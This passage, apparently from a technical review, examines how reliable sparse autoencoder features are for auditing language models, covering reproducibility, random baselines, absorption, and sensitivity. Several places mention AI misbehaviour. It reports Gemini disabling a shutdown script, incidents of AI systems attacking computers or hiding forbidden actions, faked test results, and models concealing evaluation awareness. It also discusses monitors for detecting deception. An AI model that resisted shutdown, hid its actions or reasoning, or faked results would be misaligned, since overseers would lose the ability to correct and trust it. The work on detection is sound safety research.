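Anthropic added SAE features to its checks alongside several other tools. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features. It also used natural language autoencoders in that audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say these helped diagnose unwanted behaviour and revealed evaluation awareness that the model had not expressed. The system card for Mythos Preview, published in April, includes the first use of the transcript monitor on this scale.

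In June, Anthropic still called SAEs a valuable tool for characterising safety-relevant behaviour. Researchers usually found a worrying transcript first and then identified its important features, which they could use as probes on other transcripts.

By autumn, some of the new work did not involve dictionaries. Anthropic's October research update concerned the *Jacobian lens*, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that gives the effect of each input number on each output number, so it is closely related to the gradients used in attribution. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get one linear map per layer. The improved version in the update groups similar activations, fits a separate map to each group, and gives little weight to groups with poor readouts. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's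 reasoning more reliably than the original.

Anthropic now has stronger reasons to read activations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites a system card finding that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the company's newest models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Someone who reads only its text may therefore miss more of what leads to an action. This supports internal monitoring in general, and a probe, a verbalizer or a Jacobian lens could work as well as an SAE. It is uncertain how large a part SAE features still play in the autumn system cards.

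### What DeepMind and Anthropic now prioritise

DeepMind lowered the priority of SAE research in March 2025. Smith and colleagues write that the harmful-intent result alone would not have made them change direction, but other groups had also reported disappointing results for detection, steering and unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a model). Most successes that included a fair comparison with other methods came from narrow or artificial tasks.

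Smith and colleagues argue that if SAEs are eventually going to help with hard problems such as detecting a deceptive model, they should already make something possible that simpler methods can't do. One objection is that an immature method may need years to beat well-tuned alternatives. They partly allow for this, saying that it is very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that better training could fix, and that they might return to the subject if researchers solved some of the main problems. But they think the field has probably invested too much in SAEs, and they want future work to study why SAEs fail at practical tasks rather than try to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity.

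The DeepMind team kept SAEs for exploratory debugging, for cases where a model does something mysterious and nobody has a hypothesis yet. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes the same position nine months later. In it, the team calls SAEs a powerful tool for discovery without labels, but advises researchers who have a clear target to build a dataset for it. The team also regrets spending much of 2024 on improving reconstruction, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable for any practical purpose.

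The same document describes a case that the team solved without examining the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems and had been told that it would shut down at a certain point, but it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers first tried the easiest method, reading the model's written reasoning, and found that the model seemed confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. An SAE might have shown a feature for survival or resistance, and a researcher who trusted its label could have reached a more alarming conclusion.

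Anthropic announced its own change of direction on 3 December 2026. Lindsey explains that the interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but that over the previous year it shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that doesn't show in models' text and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also does basic research on how models think and generalise.

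DeepMind and Anthropic have therefore both moved away from full decomposition, which was the most ambitious reason for building dictionaries. DeepMind was responding mainly to tests in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods, while Lindsey points to growing demand, including from real incidents in which AI systems attacked computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents need to find out what led to a particular action, and they can use any tool that works.

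### The cost of keeping a dictionary up to date

Smith and colleagues describe the initial cost of training SAEs as a major drawback. An SAE has far more adjustable numbers than a probe. If an activation has 5,000 numbers and the dictionary has 1 million features, the encoder and decoder have about 5 billion adjustable numbers each, or 10 billion in total. A linear probe on the same activation has 5,001. The SAE also needs activations from a large body of text, whereas a probe may need only a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

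Once a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE has been trained, computing one feature's strength uses only one row of the encoder and takes about as much work as running a linear probe, so a company can monitor 50 chosen features out of a million without computing the rest. A TopK SAE needs more computation because it has to compute every value to find the largest ones.

A company has to repeat this work when its model changes. A model trained from scratch has its own arbitrary coordinates, so an old dictionary's directions are meaningless for it. After smaller updates, an old dictionary may still work fairly well, but some features can change their meaning or effect, as Anthropic saw during the training of Mythos Preview. At about $200 per million features, labeling four dictionaries of 1 million features for each of ten model versions would cost roughly $8,000. Checking that the important labels are correct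 and that the features still have the expected effects takes much more work than labeling.

Fine-tuning an existing SAE takes less compute than training a new one, and it worked about as well in DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend starting with an SAE trained on ordinary pre-training text and fine-tuning it on a small amount of chat data. They also tried resetting some of the features to random values first, to make room for concepts specific to chat, but this didn't improve detection and may have made the features harder to interpret.

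Public dictionaries save people who study open models most of the initial work. DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2, a collection for its Gemma 3 models, even after lowering the priority of SAE research. Qwen-Scope and Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B do the same for other model families. But a public dictionary fits only the model and layer it was made for, and outside auditors can't use any of these collections on a closed model because they have no access to its activations.

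A probe also has to be retrained for a new model, but this takes little compute once the labelled examples exist, and developers can reuse those examples for every later version. Smith and colleagues expect developers to find many practical uses for probes as low-compute monitors of unsafe behaviour. An SAE is easier to justify when many investigators share one dictionary and keep asking new questions about the same model.

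## Whether dictionaries can be reproduced and beat random baselines

A company that reuses one dictionary for many investigations assumes that the dictionary's features reflect the model rather than chance effects of a single training run. Nobody can check this directly, because a language model's true features are unknown. A wrong dictionary could still have the low reconstruction error and readable labels that developers usually cite as evidence. Researchers have therefore tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, compared them with partly random SAEs, and trained the same SAE repeatedly to see whether the same features reappear.

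### Recovering known features from artificial data

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 directions active at a time. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, an advantage nobody has with a real model. For every true direction, the researchers found the most similar feature in the dictionary.

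In the easier version of the test, where all true directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a feature with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In the more realistic version, the most common directions were active up to 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

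A rough calculation shows how an SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong features. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it, so it accounts for 0.34², or about 12%, of the activation's squared length. If each of 20 successive choices removes 12% of what is left, only 0.88²⁰, or about 8%, remains. Twenty well-chosen directions could thus explain around 90% of the variance even if all of them are wrong.

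Real features are also correlated, which this test ignores. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide artificial data with correlated features and hierarchies, in which some features can occur only with a more general one. They describe it as a minimum test, since an SAE that fails when activations really are sums of feature directions is unlikely to work on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on this data with 20 active features. BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance, but the average similarity between a true feature and its closest match was only 0.32. TopK reached 90% and 0.64.

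### Freezing parts of an SAE at random values

On real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. In the first, the decoder's directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns when each feature should fire. In the second, the encoder's weights stay random, so training can adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder. In the third, the "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

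The idea for the soft-frozen version came from watching an SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, most directions had barely moved, but the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

The researchers used some of the standard tests for SAEs, including sparse probing and causal editing. Causal editing takes a prompt about Paris, replaces some feature strengths with those from a prompt about Tokyo, and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French. The score is the average of success on the targeted fact and success at leaving other facts alone. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

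| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE's labels were almost as accurate as the trained SAE's, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.90. In causal editing, the trained SAE scored about 0.72 to 0.74 across the less sparse settings, while the soft-frozen SAE reached 0.78 with 320 active features.

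Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every test. The frozen decoder comes closest in probing, and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest in causal editing. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so some real differences may have gone undetected.

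The baselines are also less random than they sound. Labels and probes depend on when a feature fires, which the encoder decides, and a frozen decoder leaves the encoder free to learn. The soft-frozen decoder can learn a lot too. Let r be a feature's random starting direction and u a meaningful direction at right angles to it. The constraint allows

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with u. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen feature has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of any particular true direction, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough for a successful edit. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only 0.31, the editing score fell to 0.68.

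On the causal editing test, an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it fails on the targeted fact and leaves all the others intact. On a later layer of Gemma 2 2B and on Llama 3 8B, every version, including the trained SAE, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The test therefore provides little evidence about any of the dictionaries in these two cases.

The experiment refutes the argument that a dictionary scoring well on these tests must contain the model's own features. It does not show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs, and they recommend reporting all three baselines alongside any new design.

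### Readable features in untrained networks

Another way to test the evidence from labels is to randomise the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A random copy has learned nothing about language, so its SAE can't reveal any learned concepts.

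In many settings, especially with the larger models, labels for the random copies' features were about as accurate as labels for the trained models' features. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. Label scores then fell almost to chance, so the scoring method was working.

The likely explanation is that a random network still preserves patterns in its input. If the network always receives the same vector for the word "cat", an SAE can learn a feature for "cat", and a labeller will describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In random models it stayed low, so most features responded to only one or a few tokens.

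Heap and colleagues therefore recommend routine comparison with random models. For an auditor, an accurate label such as "the word 'secret'" is weak evidence about what the model has learned, because an untrained network could have produced the same feature.

### Training the same SAE twice

A random seed sets the initial values for SAE training. If the features belong to the model, changing the seed shouldn't change them much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, but with different seeds. They matched the features of the two dictionaries to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both gave the same match, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

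Two dictionaries for Pythia 160M, each with about 32,000 features, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in an average dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. The shared proportion was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs.

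Unmatched features were less interpretable on average, but many had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The closest feature in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words. A single training run therefore misses features that a person would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

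In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each feature has a similar direction in another run. About 52% of the features appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% appeared in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the model and dictionary were small and the matching rule was looser. The rule compared only decoder directions and allowed several features to match the same one.

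Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features fired less often, and their labels more often described surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% of the stable features' labels. These results are reassuring about a dictionary as a whole but less so for an auditor, because a feature with little average effect could still matter greatly in the few situations where a fault occurs.

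About 8% of the features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens of training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features, but they explained less of the variance (83% to 86%, compared with 89% for the main TopK SAEs).

Together, however, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 true features pointed in unrelated directions and another 20 all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features they learned for the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. An investigator whose feature is missing from a second dictionary may therefore still find the same information in a group of that dictionary's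 features.

Stability also distinguished a trained model from a random one better than label scores did. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the labels could still score well, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

Some of the inconsistency is avoidable. In a position paper on feature consistency, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features of TopK SAEs with suitable design choices. This does not mean that 80% of features are shared, because the average can include many poor matches. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and briefly trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features.

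### Similar scores with different features

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They trained four SAE designs on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared the results with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction approached the 500-million-token level early, probing accuracy was broadly similar, and several other scores rose and fell without a clear trend.

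The features were much slower to settle. The table gives the share of features in Gemma 2 2B dictionaries that had a close match in the 500-million-token version, by the same strict rule that Paulo and Belrose used:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Under a looser rule, which requires only that matching by encoder and matching by decoder pick the same partner, 67% of the BatchTopK features had a counterpart after 5 million tokens. But a feature and its counterpart can differ in meaning. In one ReLU pair with moderate similarity, the first feature responded to medical words and the second to mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random values. If so, part of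 the agreement comes from the shared start rather than the data.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that small amounts of data are often enough when only the overall scores matter, but that anyone drawing conclusions from individual features should check that those features are reproducible. Debugging and auditing nearly always depend on individual features, so they usually need this check.

### A few very large activations

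Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the features that mattered most to several models were less reproducible than other features. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 randomly chosen features.

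The cause is a small number of *massive activations*, extremely large values that early layers write at a few tokens and that draw attention from other tokens. They can place up to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along the first principal component, which Delisle and Tan call PC1. An SAE has to reconstruct this direction accurately to get a low loss, but it can do so in many ways.

Suppose the activation is (6, 0), with PC1 as the first coordinate. One feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 6 reconstructs it exactly. Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 5, also reconstruct it exactly because their second coordinates cancel. TopK training does not favor the single feature as long as both solutions fit within the limit on active features. Another seed could produce two directions at a different angle. If an investigator ablates the (0.6,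 0.8) feature, the reconstruction becomes (3, −4). This halves the PC1 part and introduces a large error in the second coordinate, so the feature looks very important.

An L1 penalty favours the single feature, whose strength is 6, over the pair, whose strengths add up to 10. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

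Massive activations also inflate reconstruction scores. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

total unexplained share = w × (unexplained share along PC1) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share elsewhere)

For Qwen 2.5 7B, only about 0.1% of the variance lies outside PC1 (1 − w ≈ 0.001), so the SAE could explain 99.96% of the total variance and still leave 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Most of the information that investigators care about is outside PC1.

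The proposed fix is to subtract the PC1 component from each activation before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, and the error outside PC1 fell by up to 34%. People using an existing dictionary can instead leave out features whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removes at most 4% of the features from the ranking, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 have a match.

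Removing PC1 matters most when investigators choose features by ablation. It also made crosscoders, the joint dictionaries for comparing two models, more consistent, raising the share of their top 50 features with a match from 3–4% to 83–93%. But it hardly changed probing accuracy, and the share of matching features in the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%.

Some models, such as Gemma 2 2B and 9B, don't need the correction because about 90% of their top features already had a match. Some public SAEs also avoid most of the problem because their developers rescaled the activations or excluded extreme ones, so an auditor has to prepare activations the same way before using these SAEs. Delisle and Tan found that on unfiltered activations, the error outside PC1 in Qwen-Scope dictionaries was typically about 99 times the reported total error. After they removed the extreme activations,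 the two errors were nearly equal at the layers they tested.

### What SAEBench measures

Many of these studies take their tests from *SAEBench* (2025), the standard collection for comparing SAEs. It includes tests of reconstruction, unlearning, and absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined the tests of overall quality by rerunning them on the same SAE, tracking SAEs' scores during training, and applying some of the tests to artificial data with known features.

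| Test | What it measures | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether a few features detect a known concept | Agrees fairly well with recovery of known features, but good SAEs all score near the maximum |
| Label accuracy | Whether a label predicts where its feature fires | Repeatable, but artificial data can't show whether it is valid |
| RAVEL | Causal editing, as in the Paris example | Overall score repeatable, but artificial data can't show whether it is valid |
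| Spurious correlation removal | Whether ablating features removes a bias from a classifier | Ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether ablating one class's features harms only that class's probe | No correlation with recovery of known features at the usual setting |

Scores on the last two tests sometimes fell during training, when an SAE should be improving. Targeted probe perturbation is also very noisy. With 50 ablated features, one SAE averaged 0.094 over five runs, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to show a real difference. Chanin advises against using either test. The irregular results that Ghosh and colleagues got on these tests may be noise, which weakens part of their evidence. Their central finding rests on reconstruction and feature matching, which are measured separately.

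Even on the more reliable tests, a higher *SAEBench* score doesn't mean that an auditor will find more faults. Sparse probing uses labelled examples to pick the best features from tens of thousands, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault can't do. It also compares SAEs only with each other, not with the linear probes that usually beat them.

### Repeating a finding with a second dictionary

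A feature found in only one dictionary can still be useful if it leads an investigator to evidence that can be confirmed without the SAE. In Anthropic's auditing game, one feature led an auditor to the planted documents, which would have been evidence even if no other dictionary had contained that feature. The case for relying on such a feature is much weaker when the feature itself is the evidence, for instance when someone concludes from a deception feature that a model intended to deceive.

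It also doesn't help with faults for which the dictionary has no feature. Suppose each training run has a 30% chance of producing a feature for a certain fault, and the runs are independent. There is a 70% chance that one dictionary lacks the feature, and a 0.7³, or about 34%, chance that three dictionaries all lack it. An auditor who reports that no worrying feature was active should therefore say how many dictionaries she searched.

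A second dictionary must come from a different random seed, which public collections may not provide. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so agreement between two of them could come partly from that shared seed. The auditor should run both dictionaries on the same texts and check whether a feature in the second fires in the same places as the original feature and has the same effect when ablated. If no single feature does, she should look for a small group that together match the original feature.

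Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature's recurrence across dictionaries doesn't by itself validate an interpretation of it. Even a perfectly matched feature can easily have a misleading label, so the auditor still has to test both the label and any causal claim.

If training a second SAE would take too much compute, the auditor can instead train a linear probe on hand-corrected examples of the feature. If the probe detects the same property in new texts, the model's activations carry that information regardless of how any SAE divides them.

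## How single features mislead an investigator

Even a feature that reappears in every training run can mislead an investigator who applies its label to a particular text. If the label is "deception", she may conclude that deception is present when the feature fires and absent when it doesn't. She can catch false alarms by reading the flagged texts, but those texts don't include the cases the feature misses. Most documented failures produce missed cases.

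### General features with gaps

In *absorption*, a general feature stays at zero where a more specific one fires. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found it in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested. They studied first letters because whether a word starts with S is unambiguous. In one Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a feature fires on most words that start with S and looks like a clean detector for the letter. But it stays at zero on "short", where a feature specific to that word fires instead.

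The cause is the pressure towards sparsity. Suppose "starts with S" has direction u and "short" has direction v, both of length 1 and at right angles, so the activation for "short" is u + v. Separate features for u and v need two active entries with a total strength of 2. If the "short" feature instead has direction (u + v)/√2, it reconstructs the activation alone with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. This solution has a lower L0 and L1, as "French legal text" did in the contract example. The "starts with S" feature must then switch off on "short", because otherwise the decoder would add u twice. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C2R* that L1 and TopK training both favour such solutions in a two-feature setting.

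Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause on artificial data with four true features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature could occur only alongside a more general one, the SAE's version of the general feature stopped firing wherever the specific one was present.

In Gemma, the feature for "short" still carries the information about the letter. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to a probe for S as the general feature's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much. Ablating it damaged the model's spelling far more than ablating any other feature active on "short". Once the probe's direction was removed from the feature, ablating it had little effect.

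*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.49 in a BatchTopK SAE with about 65,000 features, 40 of them active on an average token. This means that for about half of the words whose first letter a linear probe could read, the letter's own features stayed at zero and a more specific feature carried the information. The rate generally rises as SAEs become larger and sparser. First letters are unusual concepts because each covers a great many specific words, so the rate for a concept like deception could be quite different.

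In an audit, absorption can hide cases that have their own feature in the dictionary. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for general deception and another for faked test results. The general feature may stay at zero when a model fakes test results, so an auditor who filters transcripts by that feature would miss those cases. Ablating the general feature wouldn't stop the faking either. An investigator who starts from a bad output is better off because she can use attribution or ablation to find the specific feature, as was done with ablation for "short".

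### Split and mixed concepts

*Splitting* spreads one concept over several features. This can be harmless, as when Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lowercase L and another for an uppercase L, both easy to recognise. But the general concept can also disappear. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a dictionary with features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. In their BatchTopK SAE, capturing a first letter took three features on average.

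Some fragments have no recognisable meaning. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes a yes-or-no property that SAEs split among ten or more features. Each feature fired on a small set of examples with nothing obvious in common, and the sets hardly overlapped. The dictionaries had room to represent other properties instead. Similar fragments appeared with other random seeds and other training data, so chance can't be the whole explanation. An auditor who finds such a fragment sees a weak, apparently random signal, and ablating it affects only the few cases it covers. She would probably need labelled examples to find the rest of the group.

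SAEs can also put several concepts into one feature. Sparsity can cause this, as the "French legal text" feature showed. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different cause, called hedging, which occurs when the dictionary is too small to give every concept its own feature and the concepts are correlated.

Suppose a general concept u is present in every example and a specific concept v in 20% of them. Their directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and the dictionary has room for one feature, which always fires with strength 1. If the feature's direction is u, the squared error is 1 whenever v is present, or 0.20 on average. If the direction is u + 0.2v, the error is 0.04 in 80% of the examples and 0.64 in the rest, or 0.16 on average. The reconstruction loss is therefore lower when some of v is mixed into a feature that should represent only u.

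To look for hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 features to trained SAEs, continued the training, and measured how much the old features' directions shifted along the new ones. All the SAEs they tested, with up to 65,536 features, showed some hedging, and those with 4,096 features or fewer showed far more. In a separate test, they added a single feature, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old feature whose direction shifted most along the new one responded to an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

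A feature mixed in this way responds slightly to related concepts, and steering with it also pushes the model towards them. The surprising effects of steering strength that Anthropic saw in Mythos Preview are a separate problem. Changing the dictionary size doesn't help much, because small dictionaries have more hedging and large ones have more absorption.

### Texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature

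A feature's *sensitivity* is the share of suitable texts on which it fires. The "living room" feature missed one obvious kind of text, French translations, but often the misses follow no visible pattern. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity without using labels. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts that activated the feature, had the model write ten similar texts, and counted how many also activated the feature.

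In a Gemma Scope dictionary with 1 million features, 1,347 of the tested features had a label score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth. The new texts were fair tests, because people who didn't know which texts were which rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the original excerpts, compared with 83% for other excerpts that had activated it.

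A label can score well despite low sensitivity because the inactive examples in the scoring test are usually random texts. Suppose a feature fires on only a tenth of all texts about watermelons. Random texts rarely mention watermelons, so the test includes few of the missed cases, and the label "watermelons" still scores well.

Most features did well in this study, with average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with 1 million. But Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries. Some fired too rarely to provide 15 excerpts in 2 million tokens, and others stopped firing when the researchers cut the excerpts to about 20 tokens. An auditor may well need these features, since a fault can be rare or depend on a long context.

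Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a cause of low sensitivity in TopK SAEs. Using GPT-2, they compared feature activity on texts and their paraphrases. In their largest SAE, with 12,288 features and K = 128, features that fired on at least half of all inputs stayed active on 96% of paraphrases, compared with only 58% for features that fired on 0.5% to 5% of inputs.

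The researchers then varied the dictionary size and K separately. Raising K from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of the rarer features from 0.645 to 0.497, while dictionary size made almost no difference. When K is large, features near the cutoff have similar scores, so a small change in wording can reorder them. One feature ranked 128th on the original sentence, just inside the cutoff, and 155th on a paraphrase. The features closest to the cutoff disappeared in 94% of cases, and those farthest from it in 0.6%. Reconstruction improved as K rose, so a developer who chose K by reconstruction error alone would have made the rarer features less reliable without noticing.

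These two studies partly disagree. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity hardly depended on how often a feature fires, and that SAEs with more active features had higher average sensitivity. Most of their evidence comes from JumpReLU SAEs, which don't limit how many features can fire at once. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over each text before testing, whereas an SAE normally processes each token's activations separately. They also left out features that fired on less than 0.5% of inputs, so their results don't cover a feature for a fault that occurs in one input in a thousand.

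### Information outside the dictionary

Some concepts have no feature in the SAE. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that every SAE for a language model misses some concepts, because the model has more concepts than any SAE has features. They therefore recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 features on artificial data that contain four times as many concepts.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) shows how to tell a missing concept from an absorbed one. A low absorption rate can mean that an SAE has no general feature to absorb. In the paper's ReLU SAEs, the absorption rate for first letters was at most 7.8%. But in the sparser of these SAEs, with fewer than about 50 active features, the best feature for a letter fired on only 9% to 70% of the words that start with it, and no other feature took over the rest, so these SAEs had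 no true feature for the letter.

A missing concept is a worse problem for an auditor than an absorbed one. If a specific feature has absorbed the concept, the auditor may still find it by reading more of the active features. That won't help if the dictionary lacks the concept, as Anthropic suspected when its SAE showed nothing about graders.

Information that an SAE's features miss ends up in the reconstruction error. Bussmann and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE explained 72% of the variance in the activations, so it left out more than a quarter. Squared error weights a direction by its variance, regardless of its importance. An SAE that ignores a concept accounting for 0.5% of the variance therefore loses only half a percentage point of explained variance, which is easy to overlook.

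The loss can still matter a great deal. In Smith and colleagues' harmful-intent experiment, the 0.048 drop in AUROC on unfamiliar prompts raises the chance of ranking a random harmful prompt below a random harmless one from about 0.1% to about 5%. That probe could use every active feature, so an auditor who reads only a handful of labels has even less information. If she has a probe with direction w for the property, she can compute w · (h − ĥ) on her own texts to see how much of the probe's signal the SAE leaves out.

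### What an inactive feature tells an auditor

To see how these misses affect an audit, suppose 200 of 10,000 transcripts contain deception, and a feature labelled "deception" fires on 40% of those 200 and on 1% of the others.

| | Feature fires | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive transcripts | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Other transcripts | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 178 | 9,822 | 10,000 |

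The feature flags 178 transcripts, 80 of them correctly, and misses 120 deceptive ones. A flag is strong evidence, since it raises the probability of deception from 2% to 45%. An inactive feature lowers the probability only from 2% to 1.2%. If the auditor already had other reasons to think a transcript was 50% likely to be deceptive, an inactive feature would lower her estimate only to 38%.

Reading several related features helps if they miss different cases. With five such features that fire independently, the auditor would catch about 184 of the 200 deceptive transcripts, but she would also get about 480 false alarms, so only 28% of the flags would be right. In practice the features won't be independent. Absorption makes the group more useful, because one feature fires where another does not. If the dictionary lacks the concept, all five may miss the same cases.

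The 40% is known only because the example is invented. A feature's label doesn't indicate its sensitivity, which can be below 0.2 even when the label scores above 0.9. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that, because of splitting and absorption, an activation can contain information even when the feature for it is inactive.

If the auditor has labelled examples, she can measure how often a probe misses deception. Suppose she trains a linear probe on some of them and tests it on 500 other deceptive transcripts. If it catches 450, its sensitivity is 90%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. With the same 1% false alarm rate, the probe would miss 20 of the 200 deceptive transcripts, and the probability of deception in an unflagged transcript would be 0.2%. If that is too high, she can lower the probe's threshold and accept more false alarms. She can't do this with the SAE feature,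 because it is exactly zero on all 120 deceptive transcripts it misses.

The investigator could use the same labelled examples to measure the SAE feature's sensitivity. But she could also train a probe on them, and no SAE's features matched the probe in the first-letter tests. The probe's measured error rate applies only to data like the test set, and she can't measure an error rate for a fault nobody has thought of. When she is looking for such a fault, an active feature is a useful lead, but an inactive one is very weak evidence that the fault is absent.

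### What labels and average scores leave out

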